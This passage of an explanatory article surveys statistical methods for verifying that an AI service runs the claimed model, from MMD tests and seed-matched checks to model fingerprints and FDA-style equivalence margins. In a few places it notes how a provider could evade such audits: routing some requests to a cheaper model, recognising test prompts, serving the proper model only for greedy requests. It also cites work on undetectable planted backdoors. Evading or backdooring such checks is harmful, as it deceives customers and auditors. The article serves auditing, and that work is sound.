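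Two models can share invariances and still disagree. If one model calls every sentence offensive and the other calls none offensive, no edit changes either model's answer, so they get a perfect score while disagreeing every time. To look for disagreements directly, a tester could change the third step to search for the edit that makes the two models' outputs differ most.

Such a search can take many runs. If a sentence has ten words that can change and ten possible replacements for each, trying every one-word replacement takes 100 runs of each model, and a greedy search repeats this after every edit it keeps. The tester also needs to rerun both models on any disagreements the search finds, to check that they recur. If a model's output changes between runs on 1% of inputs, a search through 10,000 candidates will find about 100 apparent disagreements between two identical copies, or more if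 it favours near ties.

A disagreement that persists across repeated runs proves that the models don't always behave the same. It doesn't show how often customers will encounter a difference, because the tester searched for unusual inputs. To estimate that, the tester needs to count disagreements on a random sample of the prompts customers send.

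## Comparing the distributions of responses

Counting disagreements works best when each model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the models sample their answers, two responses from one model can differ as much as responses from two different models. A tester can instead collect many responses to each prompt from each model and check whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

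### What the average response leaves out

A simple way to compare two collections of responses is to embed them and compare the average embeddings. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. On one prompt, model A's response embedding is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability, and model B's is (0, 1) or (0, −1), also with equal probability. Both averages are (0, 0), so the distance between them is zero, yet the two models never give the same response.

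Reporting the amount of spread as well wouldn't help, because every response from either model is exactly 1 away from the average.

The self-comparison from the previous section reveals the difference. A and B disagree every time, while two runs of the same model disagree half the time, an excess of 50 percentage points. But this works only because each model has two possible responses. Two long texts from the same model almost never match word for word, so every comparison would show nearly 100% disagreement and the excess would be close to zero. For long texts, we need to measure how similar the responses are, not just whether they match exactly.

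### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two responses are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of responses within each model to the similarity between the models:

$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $a$ and $a'$ are independent responses from model A to the same prompt, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent responses from model B. If the models have the same response distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the tester averages the squared MMD over them.

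The *linear kernel* is the inner product of two embeddings. In the example, the embeddings of two responses from the same model have an inner product of 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposites, which averages to zero. Embeddings from different models are at right angles, so their inner product is also zero, and so is the MMD. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD always equals the squared distance between the average embeddings, so it can't distinguish distributions that have the same average.

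A *Gaussian kernel* of width 1 gives a different result. It is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|a-b\|^2\right),$$

which takes these values in the example:

| Two responses | Squared distance | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0 | 1 |
| At right angles | 2 | 0.368 |
| Opposite directions | 4 | 0.135 |

Two responses from the same model match half the time and are opposites half the time, so their average similarity is $(1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568$. Responses from different models always score 0.368. This gives

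$$\text{MMD}^2 = 0.568 + 0.568 - 2 \times 0.368 = 0.400.$$

The Gaussian kernel succeeds because it compares more than averages. For embeddings of length 1, Hu and colleagues expand the squared MMD into a series. Its first term compares the average embeddings, its second compares how much the responses vary in each direction, and later terms compare finer details. In the example, the first term is zero and the second contributes 0.368 of the total 0.400.

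The result depends on the kernel's width, $\sigma$. In the example, the squared MMD is $(1 - e^{-1/\sigma^2})^2$. It falls to 0.0001 at a width of 10 because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one. With a very narrow kernel, only near-identical responses count as similar, which brings back the problem with exact matches. Hu and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance between responses to a separate set of prompts.

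If the true MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero, the two models' embedded responses have the same distribution on every tested prompt. The models then meet the third grade of equivalence, apart from any differences in their responses that the text encoder does not capture.

Small samples inflate the MMD if the calculation compares each response with itself. With four responses per model, two identical copies of A would have an average squared MMD of 0.22 instead of 0, and A and B would average 0.62 instead of 0.40. Leaving out these self-comparisons removes the bias, but estimates still vary by chance. A tester therefore needs to know how large a value chance alone can produce.

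### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues built a statistical test on the MMD, which they call Model Equality Testing. A customer needs only text from the service and text from a trusted copy of the model. In their simulations, the test works as follows:

1. Choose the prompts and sampling settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, asked the model to continue each one, and sampled up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1.
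2. Collect an average of ten responses per prompt from each source.
3. Compare responses to the same prompt using a string kernel, which works directly on text and needs no encoder. Theirs counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.
4. Estimate the squared MMD from these counts.
5. Draw two new samples from the trusted model, compute the MMD between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The results form the *null distribution*, which shows how large the MMD gets when nothing has changed.
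6. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of these 1,000 values that are at least as large as the observed one. If 20 are, the p-value is 0.02. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the distributions differ.

The fifth step measures the noise floor. If drawing so many extra responses is impractical, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the existing responses between the two samples and recompute the MMD after each shuffle, although this may make the test less sensitive.

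A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of change, including compression to 4 and 8 bits and watermarking, which subtly biases a model's word choice so that its text can be recognised later. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few customers would care about. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

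The string kernel can miss differences between models, much as in the east-west example. Suppose model A answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and model B answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Two responses from the same model match in both positions or in neither, which averages to one match. A response from A and one from B always match in exactly one position. The MMD is therefore zero, although the models never give the same response. The kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect a change in which tokens appear together. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a zero MMD with this kernel doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. They chose the kernel because it detected common changes with few samples, whereas a kernel that counts only exact matches needs far more.

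### What the test found in commercial services

Gao and colleagues counted a service as different only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. The 11 failures among the 31 services are therefore harder to dismiss as a harmless change of precision. The results describe services as they were in the summer of 2024, not those on sale today.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about the same as the MMD between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its responses also seemed less varied than the original's, which might come from different sampling settings as easily as from different weights.

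A service could pass on some prompts and fail on others. Fireworks' copy of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming problems and general instructions. Amazon's copy of Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia text and programming problems but failed on general instructions. A customer who tested only with Wikipedia prompts would not have detected a problem with either copy.

The MMD also doesn't measure quality. On the programming problems, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. Some pairs had similar accuracy but a large MMD, often because both failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. For example, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code where another produced nonsense.

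### Low power and honest differences

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* raises two objections to the test. The first is that it often misses compression. In experiments with similar prompts and settings, the test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to its false alarm rate of 5%. It isn't clear why these results are so much worse than those of Gao and colleagues. The later experiments shuffled responses instead of drawing new ones, but Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with either method.

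A provider can also make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. On larger models, where the test had worked better, its power fell to about 5% when the compressed version answered 20% of requests. The formula for MMD explains why. If the replacement handles a share $q$ of requests at random, the difference between the service's average kernel features and the original's shrinks by a factor of $q$, and

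$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}} = q^2\,\text{MMD}^2_{\text{full}}.$$

When 20% of responses come from the replacement model, the squared MMD is 4% of what it would be if all of them did. Random error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of responses, so the tester would need about 25 times as many, or 250 per prompt instead of ten.

The other objection is that honest services can fail the test because they run the same weights with different software. The paper cites Gao and colleagues for large differences even at a reputable provider, Together AI, but Together passed every test in their published audit. (Percy Liang, one of the audit's authors, co-founded Together. According to the audit, the company didn't learn of the research before publication.) The paper has better evidence from its own experiment, in which several services answered 100 prompts with greedy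 decoding and their outputs never exactly matched those of the same models run locally.

This second objection matters most to someone trying to prove fraud. A customer who wants the same response distribution as before would care about a difference even if software caused it. However, they can't determine from the test whether the provider changed the model, the software or the settings.

### Comparing models under the same random seed

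Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a more sensitive test that removes most of the randomness of sampling. Many serving programs choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the provider and the tester use the same seed, they add the same noise, and any difference in their tokens must come from the logits or the sampling rules.

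Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, the noise values are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the tester expects "no". The token's score is zero if the provider returned "no", and 0.3, the gap between the totals, if it returned "yes". The tester runs the whole response through a trusted copy of the model, calculates this score for each token, caps extreme values, and averages the scores. Rounding errors tend to change a token only when the totals are close, so the gaps they produce are small.

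Sharing a seed helps most with small shifts in probability. Suppose the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and its replacement with probability 0.5. With independent sampling, the excess disagreement is only 1 percentage point, by the formula in the previous section. With a shared seed, identical models never disagree, but these two disagree 10% of the time. When there are two possible answers, sharing a seed raises the excess disagreement from $(a-b)^2$ to $|a-b|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' probabilities of answering "yes".

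In experiments with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly. The method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the vectors a model stores for earlier tokens. The test by Gao and colleagues used up to 12,500 tokens from each source, though the two studies measured success differently.

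Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a provider can easily manipulate an average. They compared their seed-based method with one based on cross-entropy, which averages how improbable the tokens are under the trusted model and doesn't need a shared seed. When they adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the original's, the cross-entropy method did little better than chance, but the seed-based method still detected the compression.

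This largely solves the problem of low power, but not the problem of honest differences. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, running the weights in a different program changed the results about as much as the 8-bit compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main baseline and reported them separately. They accept that users have to decide which differences to tolerate. When the baseline included several types of hardware, the standard version of the test also couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for this model, although averages that gave more weight to rare large gaps could.

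The method also requires the original weights, knowledge of the provider's sampling code and control over the seed, so customers of a service with secret weights can't use it. If the weights are open, a customer can request greedy decoding, which doesn't need a shared seed, but a dishonest provider could then run the proper model only for greedy requests.

Another option is the rank-based uniformity test, which needs the trusted model's probabilities but no seed. For each prompt, it takes one response from the service and typically 100 from the trusted model, then ranks the service's response among them by a score based on the trusted model's probabilities. If the distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end are evidence of a difference. The test reduces each response to one number, so it can miss changes that don't affect that number's distribution.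 As mentioned in the first section, it also had trouble detecting 8-bit models.

### When settings matter as much as the model

Different sampling settings can make two different models look alike. If a model choosing between two tokens gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.7. At the lower temperature, the model would match a different model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, but only on that prompt.

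Hu and colleagues measured the effect of temperature in 41 models. They sampled each model with 32 seeds, turned the responses from each seed into a fingerprint, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the fingerprints. They then compared these distributions using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

| Comparison | Mean squared Hellinger distance |
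|---|---|
| Same model and settings, different seeds | 0.728 |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.975 |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.992 |
| Different models from the same family | 0.943 |
| Models from different families | 0.988 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 changed the responses about as much as switching to a model from another family. But this scale is hard to interpret, because even two sets of seeds with the same model and settings were 0.728 apart (first row), probably because 32 samples are too few to fit a distribution in 128 dimensions accurately. The other values are all just below 1. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of samples, the distances fell but their order stayed the same. The Wasserstein distance was 3.7 for lowering the temperature to 0.7, compared with 2.7 for models in the same family and 4.0 for models in different families.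 So the main finding holds up, although on that scale lowering the temperature changed the responses slightly less than switching families did.

A tester who doesn't know a service's settings therefore can't treat a large distance as proof of a different model. Hu and colleagues deal with this by collecting reference responses from every known model at several settings. In a test with 30 models, increasing the number of references per model from one to eight raised the accuracy of a trained classifier from 82% to 99%.

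### How much the full distribution adds

Hu and colleagues propose DistDNA, which identifies an unknown model by comparing it with a list of known ones. They tested it on 115 models at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. For each combination, they collected four responses to each of 20 prompts. Each known model had eight reference fingerprints, and they chose the model with the closest one. Random guessing would be right 0.87% of the time.

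| What the method compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Response distributions, using a Gaussian kernel | 81.29% |
| Average embedding for each prompt | 80.37% |
| Average embeddings after LLM DNA's random projection | 73.66% |

The 10.36% improvement over LLM DNA claimed in the abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 7.63 percentage points. Comparing whole distributions accounts for only 0.92 of those points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.98. The other 6.71 points come from using the averages without the random projection.

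Even that larger gain is hard to explain. A random projection to 512 numbers typically changes squared distances by about 6%, while one to 15,360 numbers changes them by only about 1%. The wider projection should therefore perform almost as well as the original averages, but its accuracy was 73.97%, barely better than the narrow one. In the test with 30 models, LLM DNA also got worse when its fingerprint grew from 512 to 1,024 numbers. These unexplained results make the comparison with LLM DNA less reliable than the comparison between averages and distributions.

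Further tests show where the spread of responses helps:

| Test | Averages | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth of cases with the closest rival models | 37.14% | 41.00% |
| New responses compared with the old references | 76.67% | 72.06% |
| Responses with the difference in averages removed | 0.87% | 27.28% |

For the last row, Hu and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of the closest reference. The result shows that the spread of a model's responses contains information about which model it is. This extra information rarely changes the answer, because the averages are usually enough to tell the models apart. At low temperatures, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so there is little spread to compare. With only four responses per prompt, estimates of the spread are also noisy, which may be why the averages did better on new responses.

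The two methods were also nearly tied on 86 commercial services, including recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The Gaussian kernel identified 86.8% of samples correctly, and the averages identified 86.4%. In 63 of its 68 errors, the kernel mistook one model for another from the same family.

Being able to identify a model by its averages doesn't imply that averages are nearly enough to establish equivalence. Identifying a model requires only one difference between it and the others on the list, and different models usually have different averages. To show that two models have the same response distribution, a tester has to rule out every kind of difference, including those that leave the averages unchanged.

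### Fingerprints from one-word answers

If the answer is a single word, a tester can measure the response distribution directly, without an encoder or a string kernel. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, picking a colour or flipping a coin. Each task came in four languages, and most models answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 1. When asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47.

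To compare two models, Bruckner calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question and averaged the results. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is 0.31 if one model always says 42 and the other says 42 or 37 with equal probability, and 1 in the east-west example.

When Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, the distance between the halves distinguished the same model from different models with an AUC of 0.971. When the two sets of answers came from different providers of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.880. The median distances show a similar pattern:

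| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model from two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The two AUCs aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses all 165 models and the second only 34 pairs of providers, covering 31 models. But the fall makes sense, because two halves of one set of answers differ by little more than sampling noise, while two providers may also use different software, precision or settings. The 0.971 is therefore too optimistic for a customer who wants to compare one company's copy of a model with another's.

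Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Since 95% of pairs of different models also pass this threshold, Bruckner overstates the result by describing these ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. In one of a few extreme cases, two providers' copies of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, well above the median for different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights or openly declared compression could explain such gaps.

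Checking a service with 16 of the 40 questions takes about 240 one-word answers and costs at most a few cents, but the test covers very little behaviour. Writer's flagship model, Palmyra X5, was 0.141 from an openly available Qwen model, about the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers. This is a good reason to investigate whether one derives from the other, but not evidence that they would write the same code.

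### Identification and equivalence

A method that picks the closest match always returns some model, even if none is close. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the right model isn't among the candidates. They set a maximum distance that would accept about 95% of samples from known models, and it also accepted 83.5% of samples from unknown ones. A classifier trained to reject unknown models reduced this to 52.2%. The task is probably hard partly because a limit loose enough to allow for unfamiliar settings also accepts other models.

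Even a correct identification doesn't establish equivalence, because the closest match for a 4-bit copy will often be its original even if the two behave differently. Lineage tests have the same limitation. To find out whether the copy behaves the same, a customer needs to compare the distance between the two models with the noise floor.

A detectable difference may also be harmless. A watermark changes the response distribution, and the test by Gao and colleagues can detect the change, but a customer who uses the model to summarise meetings may not mind slightly different wording. The p-value doesn't show whether a difference matters, because with enough responses even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

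Passing a test also doesn't prove that two models are equal, because the test may have missed the difference. A test with 77.4% power would pass an altered model about 23 times out of 100.

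## Showing equivalence, not just failing to find a difference

In the third step, the customer generalizes from the tested prompts to the prompts that matter. Providers often support this step with a test that found no significant difference between the two models. This is weak evidence, because a provider can easily get that result by testing very little.

Suppose a compressed model is 3 percentage points less accurate than the original, and 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.2 points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level misses the loss 73% of the time. A more careful provider tests a copy that is only 0.5 points worse, with the same flip rate, on 20,000 questions. The standard error is now 0.22 points and the test misses the loss only 39% of the time, so the worse copy is much more likely to pass.

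Passing McNemar's test or Model Equality Testing doesn't prove that two models behave the same, because the test may have failed to detect a difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem in deciding whether a generic drug can replace the original. In its *General Guidances*, it calls standard tests of a null hypothesis "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence" and uses a different procedure.

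### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary test assumes there is no difference unless the data show one. An equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and the provider needs enough data to reject that assumption. If the provider tests too little, the result is "equivalence not shown" instead of a pass.

For accuracy, let $d$ be the measured difference between the models, $s$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. The *two one-sided tests* procedure checks separately that the new model is not worse by $m$ or more and that it is not better by $m$ or more. With large samples and a 5% level for each test, both succeed if

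$$-m < d - 1.645\,s \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,s < m.$$

In other words, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely inside the margin. Running two tests doesn't increase the risk of a false pass, because the true difference can be beyond only one end of the margin, and the test for that end wrongly passes at most 5% of the time.

The earlier pair of models each got 800 of 1,000 questions right, with 200 flips. Their difference in accuracy is zero with a standard error of 1.41 points, so the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points. They pass the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

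A stricter margin needs a much larger test. In FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft guidance, the agency recommends enough subjects for a power of at least 80%. For two models with exactly equal accuracy, an 80% chance of passing requires about this many questions:

| Margin | 20% of answers flip | 4% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,900 | 380 |
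| 2 points | 4,300 | 860 |
| 1 point | 17,100 | 3,400 |
| 0.5 points | 68,500 | 13,700 |

Two models can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be close enough to count as equivalent. If a copy loses 0.3 points on 20,000 questions and 4% of answers flip, the 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.07 to 0.53 points. The loss is probably real, but it is well within a margin of 1 point.

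This test establishes only the first grade of equivalence, equal overall scores. The 4-bit Clef model got six fewer answers right on 31,275 questions, and the 90% interval for the difference in scores is −0.17 to +0.14 points. It would therefore pass with a margin of 0.2 points, even though 1,000 of its decisions changed.

### A limit on the share of changed answers

A customer who needs the same answers as before can set a margin on the share of answers that change. This share can't be negative, so only an upper limit is needed. Let $p$ be the share of all relevant prompts on which the two models' answers differ. The chance of seeing no changes in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

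$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 600 prompts and no changed answers, the upper bound on the share of answers that change is about 0.5%. That allows up to 5,000 changes in a million similar queries, though the true number could be zero. If the true share were above 0.5%, a test of 600 prompts would show no changes less than 5% of the time.

If $k$ answers changed, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer changes is 5%. These are the results for 1,000 prompts:

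| Changed answers | Share in the test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

A provider who wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of answers change therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a single change. A copy that changes 0.05% of answers meets the margin, but it would pass this test only 22% of the time. A test with 19,500 prompts can allow up to 12 changes, and the same copy would pass it about 80% of the time.

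The margin also has to be larger than the noise floor. The unchanged Llama model flipped 1.3% of its answers between runs, so it couldn't meet a margin of 0.5% even when compared with itself. The provider would need to remove the noise from the calculations or set a margin on how much the difference between the two models exceeds the difference between runs of the same model.

Sampling makes the test even harder, because a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs of runs. But if two sampled models match almost every time, their response distributions must be close on average, because the probability that two responses differ is at least the total variation distance between their distributions. An upper bound of 0.5% on changed answers therefore also limits the average total variation distance to 0.5%.

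### Testing the prompts that customers send

These bounds assume that the tester drew the prompts independently, from the same mixture that customers will send. A benchmark rarely meets either condition.

Suppose the 600 prompts are 60 questions, each worded ten ways. If all ten versions of a question tend to change together, the test provides little more information than 60 independent prompts would, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 4.9%.

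A different mixture of prompts can do as much damage. If no kind of prompt is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the test, the share of changed answers in use is at most $r$ times the share in the test. With $r = 10$, a bound of 0.5% becomes 5%. For a kind of prompt that the test leaves out altogether, no value of $r$ is large enough. If 5% of a customer's queries are in Welsh and the test has none, the test can't rule out that every Welsh answer changed. Even if the other 95% match the test perfectly, the bound for all queries is

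$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 5\% \approx 5.5\%.$$

The simplest remedy is to draw test prompts at random from the customer's own logs, if privacy rules allow it. Logs cover only past use, so the tester has to repeat the test when customers start using the model for something new. The tester also has to query the service that customers use, not a separate test server.

Selective reporting also makes the calculation invalid. If a copy changes 0.5% of answers, about one set of 600 prompts in 20 will show no changes. A provider who tries 20 separate sets has a 64% chance of finding at least one such set to publish. By contrast, FDA requires makers of generic drugs to submit every study of the same formulation, including failed ones, in *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), its guidance on applications to sell generics.

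Random prompts are also very unlikely to reveal a deliberately hidden difference. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted differences can't be found with any feasible number of queries.

### Three grades of bioequivalence

Drug regulators have already worked out different grades of equivalence. A generic tablet contains the same active ingredient as the original, but may release it at a different rate. In a typical study, volunteers take both products on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure each person's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration in the blood. They then take logarithms of these measurements, which turns ratios between the products into differences.

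The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) defines three grades of bioequivalence. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ be the average logarithms for the test and reference products.

*Average bioequivalence* compares only these averages:

$$-\ln 1.25 \le \mu_T - \mu_R \le \ln 1.25.$$

The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means usually has to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric on the log scale because 0.8 is 1/1.25.

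*Population bioequivalence* also compares how much the measurements vary across everyone in the population:

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2 + \sigma_{TT}^2 - \sigma_{TR}^2}{\sigma_{TR}^2} \le \theta_P,$$

where $\sigma_{TT}^2$ and $\sigma_{TR}^2$ are the total variances for the test and reference products, and $\theta_P$ is a limit that the regulator sets.

*Individual bioequivalence* asks whether each person gets about the same result from both products:

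$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2 + \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{WT}^2 - \sigma_{WR}^2}{\sigma_{WR}^2} \le \theta_I.$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ measures how much the difference between the products varies from person to person, and $\sigma_{WT}^2$ and $\sigma_{WR}^2$ measure how much one person's results vary between doses of the same product. In the second and third formulas, the FDA replaces the denominator with a fixed constant if one person's results vary very little between doses of the reference product.

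Suppose half the volunteers have an exposure of 100 on the original and 150 on the generic, and the other half have the reverse. The two products have the same average and the same spread, so the first two grades detect no difference. Yet every person's exposure changes by a factor of 1.5, which makes $\sigma_D^2 = (\ln 1.5)^2 = 0.164$. If repeated doses of either product vary within a person with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the squared distance between a generic dose and an original dose averages 0.244, about three times the average of 0.08 between two doses of the original.

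### Where the match with AI models breaks down

These grades can be applied to models by treating prompts as the volunteers and repeated runs as the repeated doses. Average bioequivalence then means equal overall scores. Population bioequivalence also compares the spread of scores across prompts, but ignores which prompt produced which score. Individual bioequivalence compares the models prompt by prompt and judges the difference against how much the original model varies between runs, much like subtracting the noise floor.

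Even individual bioequivalence is weaker than requiring the same response distribution on each item. It compares only means and variances, and it averages over people. If one person in 1,000 got ten times the exposure from the generic, that person would add only about 0.005 to $\sigma_D^2$, while the variance between one person's doses in the example above is 0.04.

Regulators mostly rely on the weakest grade, average bioequivalence, which the FDA recommends for standard studies of generic drugs in people. In its 2022 draft guidance, the FDA describes individual bioequivalence as "not currently used in the regulatory setting" and population bioequivalence as mainly for certain laboratory tests. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026 and includes more on population bioequivalence.

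This supports a provider's comparison of average scores less than it might seem to, because a drug regulator knows much more about the products than an average shows. Both tablets contain the same active ingredient, and the remaining question is mainly how fast and how completely the body absorbs it. The statistics alone would be weak evidence. The FDA's 2001 guidance sets a minimum of 12 subjects, and even if none of 12 subjects has an unusual reaction, we can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 22% of the population would have one.

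Compression changes the weights themselves, and nobody has a comparable theory of which prompts it will affect. A small change in blood concentration, which is a single number, usually has a small effect, while one changed word can reverse a model's advice. Unlike a tablet, a provider's software can detect a test by recognising its prompts.

Models are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because a tester can start a fresh session for each run and give both models the same prompt thousands of times. Researchers comparing two drugs have to wait for the first to leave a volunteer's body before giving the second.

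Some of the FDA's precautions would also work for comparing models. In its 2022 draft, the FDA warns that an outlier may represent a small group of people for whom the two products are not equivalent, so researchers shouldn't drop a result just because it is unusual. Likewise, model testers shouldn't drop a prompt just because its answer is strange. For studies that compare clinical results, the FDA also recommends a placebo group to show that the study can detect a difference. A model tester could similarly include a copy of the model known to behave differently. If that copy passes too, the prompts are too easy or the measure is too coarse, and the replacement's pass is only weak evidence that it behaves the same as the original.

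The FDA's 2026 guidance on generics also addresses whether results from the people tested apply to the people who will take the drug. Most studies use healthy adults, so if a drug is mainly for children under six, the applicant has to justify applying the adult results to them. Similarly, someone who tests a model on English exam questions and sells it for Welsh customer support should justify applying the test results to that use.

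### Setting the margin by the harm a change can do

The limits of 80% and 125% come from a clinical judgement about what difference is acceptable, and the FDA makes them stricter when mistakes are more dangerous. For some drugs, a small difference in dose can be life-threatening or cause lasting disability, so the FDA's *FY2015 Regulatory Science Research Report* recommends tighter standards for their generic versions. Under the 2022 draft, these generics have to meet both the usual limits and a limit that depends on how much the original varies within one person. They also can't be much more variable than the original.

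For other drugs, the draft loosens the limits when the original is highly variable. If the original's standard deviation within a person is 0.5 on the log scale, the limits for the confidence interval widen to about 64% and 156%, although the estimated ratio must stay between 80% and 125%. A similar rule for AI models would give a provider looser limits when the original model was erratic. That makes sense for differences in wording but less sense for answers about drug doses, because the original's occasional dangerous answers don't justify accepting a replacement that gives them more often.

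A single margin for all prompts would count a changed greeting the same as a changed drug dose. Suppose a customer handles a million queries a month, of which 1,000 ask about drug doses, and will accept at most 10 changed dose answers. That is 1% of the dose questions but only 0.001% of all queries. A random sample of 600 queries has a 55% chance of containing no dose questions. To establish the limit by random sampling, the tester would need about 300,000 queries with no changed dose answers. A targeted test of 300 dose questions with no changed answers establishes the same limit, but the tester must know how common dose questions are and select ones like those the customer receives.

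If the provider has to pass a separate test for every group of prompts, the risk of wrongly approving a bad copy stays at 5% or less, because the group that exceeds its margin would have to pass its test by mistake. But requiring a pass in every group also makes good copies more likely to be rejected. With 20 independent groups and a 95% chance of passing each, a good copy passes all of them only 36% of the time. Larger samples in each group would reduce this problem, while reporting only the groups that passed would hide it.

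Some margins need only one side. The FDA's 2022 draft asks makers of generic abuse-deterrent opioids to show that their product deters abuse at least as well as the original, so a product that deters it better is also acceptable. A customer might likewise require that a replacement model give dangerous answers no more often than the original, and set a separate limit on how many harmless requests it refuses.

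The reference has to stay fixed as well. If a provider updates a model five times and each version is within 1 point of the one before, the last could be 5 points worse than the first. Generic drug makers avoid this drift because they must compare their product with a reference standard that the FDA selects.

### What the EU accepts as "similarly safe"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a form of equivalence to determine how much testing a model needs. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

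The chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a provider to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The provider has to meet three conditions:

1. It doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that risk.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
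3. It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The status matters because it reduces outside scrutiny. Providers don't have to arrange an independent external evaluation of a model already shown to be comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for such a model, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

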